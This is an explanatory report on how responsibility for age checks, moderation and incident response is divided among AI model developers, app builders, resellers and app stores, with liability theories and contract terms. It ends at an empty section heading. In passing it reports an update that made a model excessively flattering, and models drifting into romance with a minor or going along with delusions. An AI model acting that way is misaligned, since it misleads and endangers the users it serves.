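# Who is responsible for safety when AI models reach users through other companies' apps and platforms

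## The companies between an AI model and its user

AI models often reach people through products made by companies other than the model's developer. A teenager chatting with an AI character on a phone, or a child talking to a toy, may be using a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic without ever seeing that company's name. An app store or online marketplace is often involved too, because the family found the product there. Keeping such a product safe involves checking users' ages, moderating their exchanges with the model, and responding when something goes wrong. Several companies can each do part of this work, and how they divide it varies by product.

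The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company MiniMax, trains the model and offers it to others. The app builder, which may be a large company or one person, makes a product that uses the model. The product may be a toy, a bot for an online community or a companion app, where users have ongoing, personal conversations with AI characters. The host platform is where users find or use the product, such as an app store, a marketplace, a community platform like Discord or a site for sharing models.

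The industry has no settled names for these roles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls app builders "operators" and distinguishes them from Anthropic and from end users. OpenAI calls app builders "developers". One company can also hold several roles at once. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* gives the example of leading model developers that also run computing infrastructure and sell finished products to consumers.

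Researchers call the whole arrangement an AI supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset with an owner, and each arrow shows that one was used to make another. An owner typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but generally not the full graph.

### One message from a 13-year-old

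Suppose a 13-year-old with an iPhone wants to use a companion app whose developer rents its AI model from OpenAI.

Her Apple account comes first, and it holds her birthdate and country. Because she belongs to a family group, a parent has to confirm her age before the phone can share it with apps. The parent also chooses one of three settings listed in Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*: Ask First, Always or Never. Ask First lets the child decide for each app. At this point the app builder knows nothing about her.

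The user next downloads the app from Apple's App Store, which shows an age rating and can block the download if parental controls are on. Apple can also decline to list the app or remove it later. It has a record of which account downloaded which app, but it does not see the conversations inside.

When she opens the app, the builder can find out her age in two ways. It can run its own check, from a box for typing a birth year to a scan of an identity document. Or it can request an age range from the phone, using a feature that Apple's *Declared Age Range* documents for app builders. The app specifies up to three ages, and the phone returns a range based on them. The trade publication PPC Land gives the example of an app that specifies 13, 15 and 18, which sorts users into those under 13, those aged 13 to 14, those aged 15 to 17, and adults. The builder of the companion app would learn that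 this user is 13 to 14, that a parent confirmed it, and perhaps that certain parental controls are on, but it would not get her birthdate. If she declines to share her age range, the builder learns only that she declined. Where the law requires sharing, Apple fixes the setting at Always. The builder may combine the range with whatever else it knows about her, and its own terms and privacy policy govern what it does with the result.

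The character she talks to exists mostly as a system prompt, a block of text that the app builder wrote in advance. She never sees this text, which gives the character a name and a manner and may list subjects to avoid or state that the user is a minor. The model developer limits what the system prompt can change. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a small set of hard rules that neither app builders nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Helping someone with a bomb is against a hard rule. Abusing the user is only against a default, so a user who asks for insulting jokes about herself can generally get them.

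When a user types a message into an app built on an OpenAI model, the app builder's server sends it to OpenAI along with the builder's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. It does this through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers. The builder may add a safety identifier, a scrambled label that stays the same for each user, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to an account without learning whose it is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the label but does not require it. OpenAI can therefore process the whole exchange and knows which builder sent it, but it does not receive the user's name, and it receives the user's age only if the builder included it in the text. Some builders share even less about the user. DuckDuckGo, which offers several companies' models through its own chat service, removes details such as the user's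 IP address, so that every prompt appears to come from DuckDuckGo, according to its page *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests and answers for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. A customer can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store that content and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. It also offers a newer variant that runs automated safety checks but leaves storage under the customer's control.

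An app builder can screen a user's message before sending it to the model and the answer before showing it, using its own software or OpenAI's free moderation tool. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers. It says it can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails, the user sees no text. If a customer's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. It can also block a single safety identifier without affecting the app's other users. OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as aimed at suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so some other check would have to catch a distressed conversation with a companion character.

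The answer comes back to the app builder, which can show it, change it or replace it with a helpline number. The app builder is the only company in this chain that has the girl's account, age range and full conversation history together.

Finally, the app may have a report button. Reports normally go to the app builder, and OpenAI advises builders to have a person monitor them. A parent could complain to Apple or OpenAI instead, but Apple would have no transcript. OpenAI would need to work out which customer and which user the complaint concerned, and the logs might no longer exist.

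### What the three tasks consist of

*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, a brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) at Georgetown University, divides age checking into assessing a user's age, communicating it to the service that needs it, and applying the protections for that age. Age assurance is the general term for assessing age by any method. An age signal is the message about a user's age that an operating system or app store sends to an app. Age gating is the use of that information to block a user or change what the user sees.

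Moderation means detecting prohibited content or conduct and acting on it, using software or people. It depends on written rules about what is prohibited. Incident response begins once someone discovers harm or a serious fault. The table shows what the parts of each task might look like in the 13-year-old's companion app.

| Task | Part | Example | Companies that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Assess | A parent confirms the birthdate in the child's account | Phone maker, app store, app builder, specialist checking firm |
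| Age | Signal | The phone tells the app that the user is 13 to 14 | Operating-system provider, app store |
| Age | Enforce | The app hides its romantic characters from her | App builder; app store, by blocking the download |
| Moderation | Set rules | A ban on sexual role-play with minors | Model developer, app builder, host platform |
| Moderation | Detect | A filter flags a message about self-harm | App builder; model developer, if it checks the traffic |
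| Moderation | Act | The app withholds an answer or suspends an account | App builder; model developer, by refusing the request |
| Incident response | Receive reports | A parent writes to a support address | Any company with a channel that someone reads |
| Incident response | Stop the harm | The builder switches off a character | App builder; model developer, by cutting access; host platform, by removing the app |
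| Incident response | Repair | The builder rewrites the standing instructions, or the developer retrains the model | App builder, model developer |
| Incident response | Notify | Affected families receive an explanation | App builder, which has their contact details |

The task in the last row can be hard for a model developer. If the developer has only a scrambled label for the user, it can tell the app builder that something went wrong, but it cannot write to the family.

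### Four shapes of the chain

In the simplest arrangement, one company trains the model and builds the app. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, so it controls the account, the conversation and the model. Google trains the Gemini models and makes the Gemini app, and it also runs the Android operating system and the store that distributes the app.

The companion app is different because it runs on a model rented from another company, and each company has some control. The model developer can change the model for every app at once or cut off a single customer. The app builder controls everything the user interacts with, and it can switch to another developer's model if it dislikes the terms.

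An app builder may get its model through a third company, called a reseller or model-access intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, offers many developers' models through a single API. Its *Terms of Service* require customers to follow each model developer's terms and to make their own users follow them too. OpenRouter can suspend a customer at a developer's request, and each developer keeps sole control over access to its model. By default, OpenRouter stores facts about each request, such as its length, but not the text. The exceptions are suspected child sexual abuse material and certain models for which OpenRouter or the provider may keep text to prevent abuse.

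The reseller also affects whether a model developer can tell users apart. OpenRouter passes on a scrambled version of any user label the app builder supplies. If the builder supplies none, all of its users look like one account to the developer, and a block that one person triggers can affect them all. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar system that forwards labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

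Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by contrast, runs its Bedrock service by copying the model developer's software into accounts that only AWS can enter. The developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, so AWS has taken over monitoring that the developer would do on its own API. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models, and AWS does the reviewing. It keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with Anthropic, though some customers qualify for an exemption. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers who do not reply can lose access.

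In the last arrangement, no supplier can cut off access. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and an app builder can download them and run the model on its own machines. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the developer then cannot monitor use centrally, users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and further training can remove the safeguards inside it. The developer also cannot take the model back. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

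The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and apps that use the old weights inherit the flaws. The developer also cannot trace a case of misuse back to its source, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts among the main risks of open release. Other companies may still be able to restrict the app. An app store can remove it, and if the builder rents computers to run the model, the owner of those computers can cut off service, although downloaded copies of the model remain usable elsewhere.

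### Assigned, able and liable

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people in a dispute over an AI product can easily switch from one to another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A company is causally responsible for an event if it was one of the causes. It has role-responsibility for a task or duty that belongs to its role. It is legally liable if it can face a legal sanction, and morally responsible if people can fairly blame it.

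In this account, role-responsibility means being assigned a task. For instance, OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* assigns content filters, monitoring and, where appropriate, age assurance to app builders that serve minors. Porter and colleagues propose tests for whether such an assignment is sensible. The task should be clear, suit the context and not conflict with the company's other duties, and the company should have the capabilities and support to carry it out. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, identifies ways the assignment itself can fail, including when nobody has the task, when two parties both have it, or when nobody told its holder about it.

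Whether a company can do a task depends on what it can see and control. For example, AWS can read a flagged request to a Claude Fable 5 model on Bedrock but Anthropic cannot, regardless of what any policy assigns to either company.

Legislatures and courts decide who is liable. Two companies can agree by contract that one of them will check ages, but that does not by itself settle which of them owes compensation to an injured child. Liability also does not always fall on the party that caused the harm. Porter and colleagues treat having helped cause a harm as a precondition of liability, while *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility, in which a party answers for harm it did not contribute to.

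The responsibility for a safety task, the information needed to do it, and the legal penalty for failing can fall on different companies. For example, when a girl uses an AI companion app, OpenAI's guidance makes the app's builder responsible for checking her age, but Apple has her birthdate. If the app treats her as an adult, whether the builder or Apple faces a penalty depends on where she lives.

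## Theories of why safety work is dropped when several companies share it

Philosophers, lawyers and economists have tried to explain why people skip a precaution that several of them could take. They disagree about whether the missing element is a named person in charge, the necessary information or a financial reason to act. Each explanation predicts failures at a different point between a model and its user.

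### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about governments. He argued that so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

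Part of the problem is that some excuses work for everybody. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the official who argues that someone else would have done the same thing. An app builder who skipped an age check could similarly say that the teenager would otherwise have found another app without one. Accepting this excuse would clear every builder who skipped the check, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore rejects it, and counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without that act had there been no other sufficient cause.

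On this view, ignorance is also a weak excuse. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if mistakes of that kind were likely. By the same standard, a model developer should expect teenagers to use companion apps, even if it has never heard of a particular 13-year-old user.

Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor how an organisation is set up and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. The proposal is harder to apply to a chain of companies, because a model developer, an app builder and an app store have no common superior. It would take a contract, an industry body or a government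 to appoint someone to watch for safety work that none of them is doing.

The theory predicts that companies will neglect tasks that nobody has explicitly assigned, and that after a harm each company will blame another. It is less useful for predicting which company will neglect which task, because it deals mainly with blame and barely covers what each precaution costs.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extended her analysis to machine learning. When Nissenbaum wrote, a software company typically assembled its product and sold a finished copy. Today an app builder rents its model, and the developer keeps running and changing the model after the app is on sale.

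### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) starts from this change. It argues that each company in such a chain has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it cannot see, usually only a step or two away. Apple and OpenAI both deal with the builder of the 13-year-old's companion app, but neither necessarily knows what the other is doing for that app.

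A safety process that begins with a risk assessment needs someone who knows both how the model was made and how people are using it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) likewise write that developers know their models' faults but not how the models are used, while the companies that adapt them are often smaller and less technically capable. They add that some risks arise only when two companies' components interact, so neither company can find them by testing its own component.

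For example, several companies in a chain may each add system prompt instructions to the same model. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company can see only its own instructions, although the model's behaviour depends on all of them.

Outsiders have trouble seeing the whole chain too. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model developers where the search began, so a small app builder's choice of supplier could easily be missing.

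Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways for companies to see further along the supply chain, such as tracking data as it passes between companies, checking customers' identities and purposes as banks do, and monitoring how customers use a service. They caution that the last two reveal only a step or two of the chain. Companies may also have reasons not to look further. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays inside each company, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that large providers arrange their services and contracts to keep control while disclaiming legal responsibility. Thompson would not excuse a company for ignorance it had chosen.

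If this account is right, companies will most often miss harm when recognising it requires combining facts that different companies hold, such as a user's age and the content of her conversations. The builder of the companion app can have both, so it is the natural company to act if it has the skill and a reason to.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable for an accident, meaning the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, whether or not a court finds that party at fault. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the sum of several costs, including the injuries themselves, the precautions against them, the burden of losses that fall heavily on one person, and the expense of running the legal system.

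*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) frames the test as which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court picks that party and leaves it to judge how much care to take, so the court does not have to work out the ideal amount itself.

For age checks on a companion app, the app builder seems able to prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it has the user's account and controls the screen. But the builder did not train the model, so it may lack information it needs, such as how often the model will engage in sexual role-play with a child. It may also lack money. A one-person business with no assets can't pay a judgment for millions, so the threat of liability gives it little reason to pay for age checks.

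Some writers propose spreading liability more widely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic analysis of accident law to AI and concludes that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will spend too little on preventing it.

The case for making a single party liable is strongest when one precaution is enough. Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* analyses accidents of this kind, in which the risk falls to zero if anyone takes care, so a second precaution would be wasted. AI safety checks are rarely that reliable, and a second check can be worthwhile when each one misses some cases.

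### A worked example

Suppose a fault in a companion app would cause harm of 100 and has a 20% chance of occurring. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such apps, is 20. Three companies could each run a check that halves the remaining chance of a fault. The check would cost the app builder 3, the model developer 4 and the app store 6.

If nobody checks, the total cost is 20. If only the builder checks, the expected harm falls to 10 and the check costs 3, for a total of 13. If the developer checks as well, the expected harm falls to 5 and the two checks cost 7, for a total of 12. A third check by the store would cost 6 and prevent only 2.5 of harm. No other combination costs less than 12, so it is best for the builder and the developer to check.

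Now suppose each company pays a third of any harm. The first check prevents 10 of expected harm but saves the company that runs it only 3.33. That is more than the builder's cost of 3 but less than the developer's 4 or the store's 6, so only the builder checks, and the total is 13. A check by the developer would still benefit the group, since it would cost 4 and prevent another 5 of harm, but the developer itself would save only 1.67.

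Next, suppose the builder cannot pay damages. Checking no longer saves it anything, so it stops. The developer and the store still bear a third of the harm each, and the injured users bear the rest. A check would save the developer or the store only 3.33, which is less than it would cost, so nobody checks and the total rises to 20.

Finally, suppose that each company faces the whole harm and can pay for it. The developer and the builder both check, because each saves 5 by adding its check to the other's, and the checks cost them only 4 and 3. The store doesn't check, because adding a third check would cost it 6 and save it only 2.5. The total returns to 12.

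The table adds three variations, worked out in the same way.

| Who bears the harm | Who checks | Cost of checks | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, a third | Builder | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Developer and store, a third each; builder cannot pay | Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Each company, the whole harm | Builder and developer | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Builder alone | Builder | 3 | 10 | 13 |
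| Developer alone | Developer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Developer and store, half each; builder cannot pay | Developer | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The best liability rule depends on whether the builder can pay. If the builder is solely liable, as the cheapest avoider, the total is 13 when it has money and 20 when it does not. If the developer is solely liable, the total is 14 either way. The developer is therefore the better choice when more than one builder in seven is unable to pay, even though its check costs more. Under the rule in the last row, the two solvent companies split the builder's unpaid share. The developer then has 5 to gain from a check that costs 4, so it runs the check.

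The totals do not show how much the companies would pay under full exposure. With two checks in place, the expected harm is 5, but three companies each liable for all of it would together expect to pay 15. The store would expect to pay 5 of that. It has no check worth the cost, so it might prefer to stop carrying companion apps altogether.

Real shares of blame are also harder to set than equal thirds. In some discrimination cases, for example, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) warns that each company's causal share is difficult to prove when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. It looks to American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor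 owes a share unless it proves otherwise.

The example also assumes that the checks fail independently. In practice, a builder might screen messages with the model developer's own moderation tool, and both checks would then miss the same things. The developer's check is worth its cost of 4 only if it catches more than 40% of the harm that the builder's check misses. Below that, it is cheapest for the builder to check alone.

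The example also leaves out the harm that checks can do to users. A filter that detects more harmful conversations will usually also block more harmless ones, such as a teenager asking about contraception. An age check may require an identity document that someone could later steal. The second check improves the total by only 1, so it would do more harm than good if the blocked conversations and lost privacy amounted to more than 1. Companies that are held responsible for the original harm but not for these side effects have a reason to check too much.

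### When a rule for app builders lowers safety

In the worked example, the companies decide at the same time and no regulator is involved. In practice, the model developer usually acts first and may consider what the law will later require of the app builder. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this situation with a game-theoretic model, in which each player chooses what to do by correctly anticipating the others.

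Their basic game has two companies, a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose model and a "domain specialist" that adapts it. These correspond to the model developer and the app builder. The game runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the builder, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety, or withdraws.
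4. The builder raises the safety of the product further, leaves it as it is, or withdraws.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the companies share it as agreed. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution costs four times as much. Call the developer's contribution *a*, the final level of safety *b* and the developer's share of revenue *s*. In the simplest version, the profits are:

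- Developer: *s* × *b* − *a*²
- Builder: (1 − *s*) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

If the companies split revenue evenly and there is no regulation, each receives half of the revenue from any safety it adds, and its profit is highest when it adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the builder's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer contribute nothing and rely on the builder to reach 0.49 alone. The builder would receive 0.245 and spend 0.2401, which leaves just enough profit to keep it from withdrawing. The developer would receive 0.245 and spend nothing, so its profit would rise from 0.1875 to 0.245. It therefore stops contributing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

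Safety can fall further. With an even split of the revenue, the developer does better by contributing nothing whenever the builder's minimum lies between 0.375 and 0.50, so a minimum of 0.38 would bring safety down from 0.50 to 0.38. In their calculation for a minimum of 0.49, Laufer and colleagues instead assume that the companies choose the split after they learn of the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the builder makes no profit, and safety again ends at 0.49.

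Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak minimum on the builder's safety will backfire. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of an extended game by computer, which included the product's performance as well as its safety. They found backfiring there too, when the builder's minimum was just below the unregulated level.

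Rules for both companies work much better in this model. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the builder must raise it to 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could try to agree on these levels without a regulator, but the builder moves last and would be tempted to cheat. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the builder could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5 and earn 0.3125. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it makes with no agreement. It can foresee this, so it never makes the larger contribution.

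The result depends on the assumptions that customers pay more for a safer product, everyone obeys the rules, and the companies settle the split before either does any safety work. The model also treats safety as a single quantity, so the builder can make up for anything the developer leaves out. That is plausible for a filter that either company could run, but less so for an AI model's trained tendency to go along with a user's delusions, which a builder may be unable to correct.

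*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer economic model, with different assumptions, in which a minimum safety standard does not backfire. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money, through lost reputation or penalties, and the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI model. A minimum standard for the firms never reduces safety investment by the firms or the developer, although a very strict one could make firms give up using the AI model.

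Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before negotiating the fee, so work that saves its customers trouble can earn it a higher price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the split is already fixed, so the developer gets no larger share for reducing the builder's burden. The market for model access resembles Tsoy's model in that the AI model exists before a customer signs up. But a small builder that pays a list price does not negotiate, and its particular need for safety may not affect what the developer earns.

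Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the value. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but nothing in the market brings them together to do so. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice or toxic language and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers.

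Together, the two models support the limited prediction that a developer has a reason to cut back on a protection when the law also makes builders responsible for it, customers will not pay the developer extra for it, and the legal minimum is low.

### Whether contracts can solve the problem

One reply to all these theories is that the companies can decide by contract who does the safety work. The economist Ronald Coase classically argued that if bargaining is free and everyone's legal position is clear, the parties will agree to any precaution worth more than it costs, whichever of them is initially liable.

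In the worked example, suppose the builder bears the whole harm and can pay for it. After running its own check, it still faces an expected loss of 10. The developer's check would cut that loss by 5 and cost the developer 4, so both companies gain if the builder pays the developer between 4 and 5 to run it. The total cost falls from 13 to 12 without any change in the law. A contract between the two companies can also affect which of them bears the risk of liability, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out.

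This works only if the companies in the deal bear the whole harm between them. If the builder cannot pay and the developer and the store each bear a third of the harm, those two would gain by paying the builder 3 to run its check, which would bring the total down from 20 to 13. But they would not pay 4 for the developer's check as well, because it would prevent another 5 of harm, of which they bear only 3.33. The rest of the benefit would go to users, who have no part in the negotiation.

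A deal also requires the companies to be able to negotiate with each other. When all three can pay and each bears a third of the loss, the developer needs at least 2.33 from the others to make its check worthwhile. The builder and the store would each save 1.67, so neither would pay that much alone. All three would have to agree, but the store and the developer may have no contract with each other and may not know that they serve the same app.

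Even a deal that everyone wants may cost more to negotiate than it is worth. The gain from the second check is 1, and a few hours of a lawyer's time could use that up. In a teaching handout, *The Coase "Theorem"*, Edmundson observes that courts rarely have the data to tell what level of safety would be best or how far bargaining costs have kept the parties from reaching it. A standard contract for thousands of customers is cheap, but one company writes it, and Cobbe and colleagues describe the usual terms for AI services as take-it-or-leave-it. A builder that dislikes the terms can look elsewhere, but moving an app designed around one model's quirks to another can be expensive, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*.

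Finally, each company needs a way to tell whether the other has kept its promise. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies fail to cooperate because nothing holds the builder to its word, and an enforceable contract could serve the same purpose as regulation. But to enforce a promise to check ages, a model developer would need evidence that the builder is checking them, and an API request does not normally contain any.

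## What model developers' contracts require of app builders

An app builder that signs up for a model's API accepts the model developer's standard contract, usually without negotiating. These contracts leave most of the work of protecting children to the app builder. They show who has agreed to do a task but not whether anyone does it. Researchers can only find that out by testing products, or by signing up as app builders and seeing what the model developers ask them.

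OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, lists prohibited uses. The Under 18 API Guidance adds duties for organisations that serve minors, and another guide gives advice on child sexual abuse material. The two guides are technical documentation rather than contracts, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) requires customers to use the API in line with "the applicable documentation" and to ensure that their users do the same. A builder that ignores the guides could therefore breach its contract, at least where OpenAI wrote "must" rather than "should" or "consider".

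### Age checks, filters and monitoring

The main duty in OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* concerns results. Organisations serving minors must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the content they serve through the API is safe and suitable for the users' age. OpenAI lists four steps that this "may include":

- telling minors about AI tools and how to use them responsibly
- filtering sensitive content
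- monitoring and reporting, with a way to escalate high-risk conversations
- checking ages, "where required or otherwise appropriate for your use case"

The guidance leaves many decisions to the builder of a companion app. OpenAI requires an age check if the law does. Otherwise the builder decides whether a check is appropriate and which method to use, and a box for typing a birth year might be enough. The guidance sets no response time, so escalation could mean a trained person on call or an inbox that someone checks once a week.

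It is also unclear whether an app "serves minors" if its builder labels it adults-only but 13-year-olds use it anyway. A builder that never checks ages can claim to know of no minors. The usage policies partly address this problem because they apply to every product. They prohibit underage sexual or violent role-play, exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, and promoting unhealthy dieting to them, with no exception for a builder that did not know the user's age. But OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content, so whether a scene breaks the rules can depend on the user's age, which OpenAI never receives.

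OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest changes on children as clarifications, and most of the prohibitions on harming minors were already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The changes on professional advice matter more for companion apps with characters who act as therapists. The 2025 version banned giving tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was involved. The new version explicitly applies this ban to building or offering tools that give such advice, and forbids any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials.

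OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* is more detailed but mostly optional. It recommends that builders write clear rules, provide a visible way to report abuse, and link every upload to a user. Builders that handle images should consider comparing them with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. They should also register with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, or with a local hotline. OpenAI also recommends a written incident plan that sets out who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, and who can decide what to do about offenders. It warns that its free moderation tool is no substitute for dedicated detection software. The tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text and would miss an abusive image.

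Builders can also use some ready-made filtering rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies on six subjects, including romantic role-play and harmful body ideals, that builders can give to a model that classifies content. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group that advised on the policies, said many developers otherwise start from scratch. OpenAI cautions that the policies do not include all of its internal safeguards, so an app that adopts them may still protect teenagers less well than ChatGPT does.

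### What "solely responsible" covers

The Under 18 API Guidance makes the builder "solely responsible" for ensuring that it and its users comply with the law when they use OpenAI's services. This clause covers legal compliance, not every possible harm, and it cannot remove duties that the law places directly on OpenAI. For example, Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that US platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they actually know about it. If OpenAI finds such material in an app's traffic, it must report it even if the builder should have found it first.

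OpenAI uses similar wording for GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. According to the service terms, the builder is solely responsible for a GPT's instructions and for output based on them, "as between you and OpenAI". That phrase limits the clause to the relationship between the builder and OpenAI, so it does not determine how a court would rule if a child were injured.

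With GPTs, OpenAI is both the model developer and the host platform. It has the user's account and runs the conversation, so it is better placed than the builder to check ages or investigate a complaint, but the contract still assigns responsibility to the builder. OpenAI also reserves the right to review or remove third-party apps that connect to ChatGPT but accepts no obligation to do so.

Contracts can also shift the cost of a harm to the app builder. OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, which its Services Agreement has probably replaced, required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications. If a family sued OpenAI over a companion app, for example, the app's builder would have had to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees. This would have protected OpenAI mainly when the customer was a large company, because a builder with no money couldn't pay.

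Anthropic's stated reason for assigning so much to builders is that they are best placed to deal with the risks of their own products, because they control the design, the user base and the flow of content. This is close to Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider, and it is convincing for age checks. It is less convincing for faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to drift into romance with a user who has said she is 13. The developer trained the model and can look for the same fault across many customers' apps.

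### Audits and outside testing

OpenAI reserves the right to audit organisations that serve minors. A builder that cannot demonstrate compliance may receive a warning, and can lose access to the API for repeated or serious failures. Anthropic goes slightly further, stating in its guidelines for organisations serving minors that it "will periodically audit" them.

Neither company's guidelines set a timetable for audits, list the records a builder must keep, or commit the company to publishing the results. Readers therefore cannot tell how many audits either company has carried out, if any. OpenAI has, however, cut off some builders' access, including that of the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear.

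Outsiders could help check compliance, but OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who deliberately tries to get a companion app to misbehave may therefore be breaking the rules meant to keep the app safe. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It finds that the restrictions vary widely in how strict and specific they are, and identifies particular complications for security researchers.

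### Blocking one user instead of the whole app

If a model developer cuts off an app because of one abusive user, the app's other users lose the service too. Safety identifiers let the developer act against only that user. These are labels that the app builder can send with each user's requests, and the builder can make one by scrambling the user's email address or internal account number.

The labels are optional, but builders have a strong reason to use them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when an app's traffic contains too many signs of hacking, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation if the builder does not send labels. If the builder does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

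In other high-confidence cases of abuse, OpenAI blocks the label from its models altogether, and it currently cannot unblock individual labels. The builder can have these notices sent to its support staff. The builder needs to stop the blocked person from opening another account, which would normally have a new label.

The system depends on builders implementing it carefully. Labels do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so an app that handles both text and images has to send the label to each API separately. OpenAI's child-safety guide tells builders to put the label for images in a particular field, but its documentation on safety checks treats that field as deprecated.

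A label also carries no information about age, so OpenAI cannot use it to find out whether a heavy user is 13 or 40.

### Zero data retention and children's data

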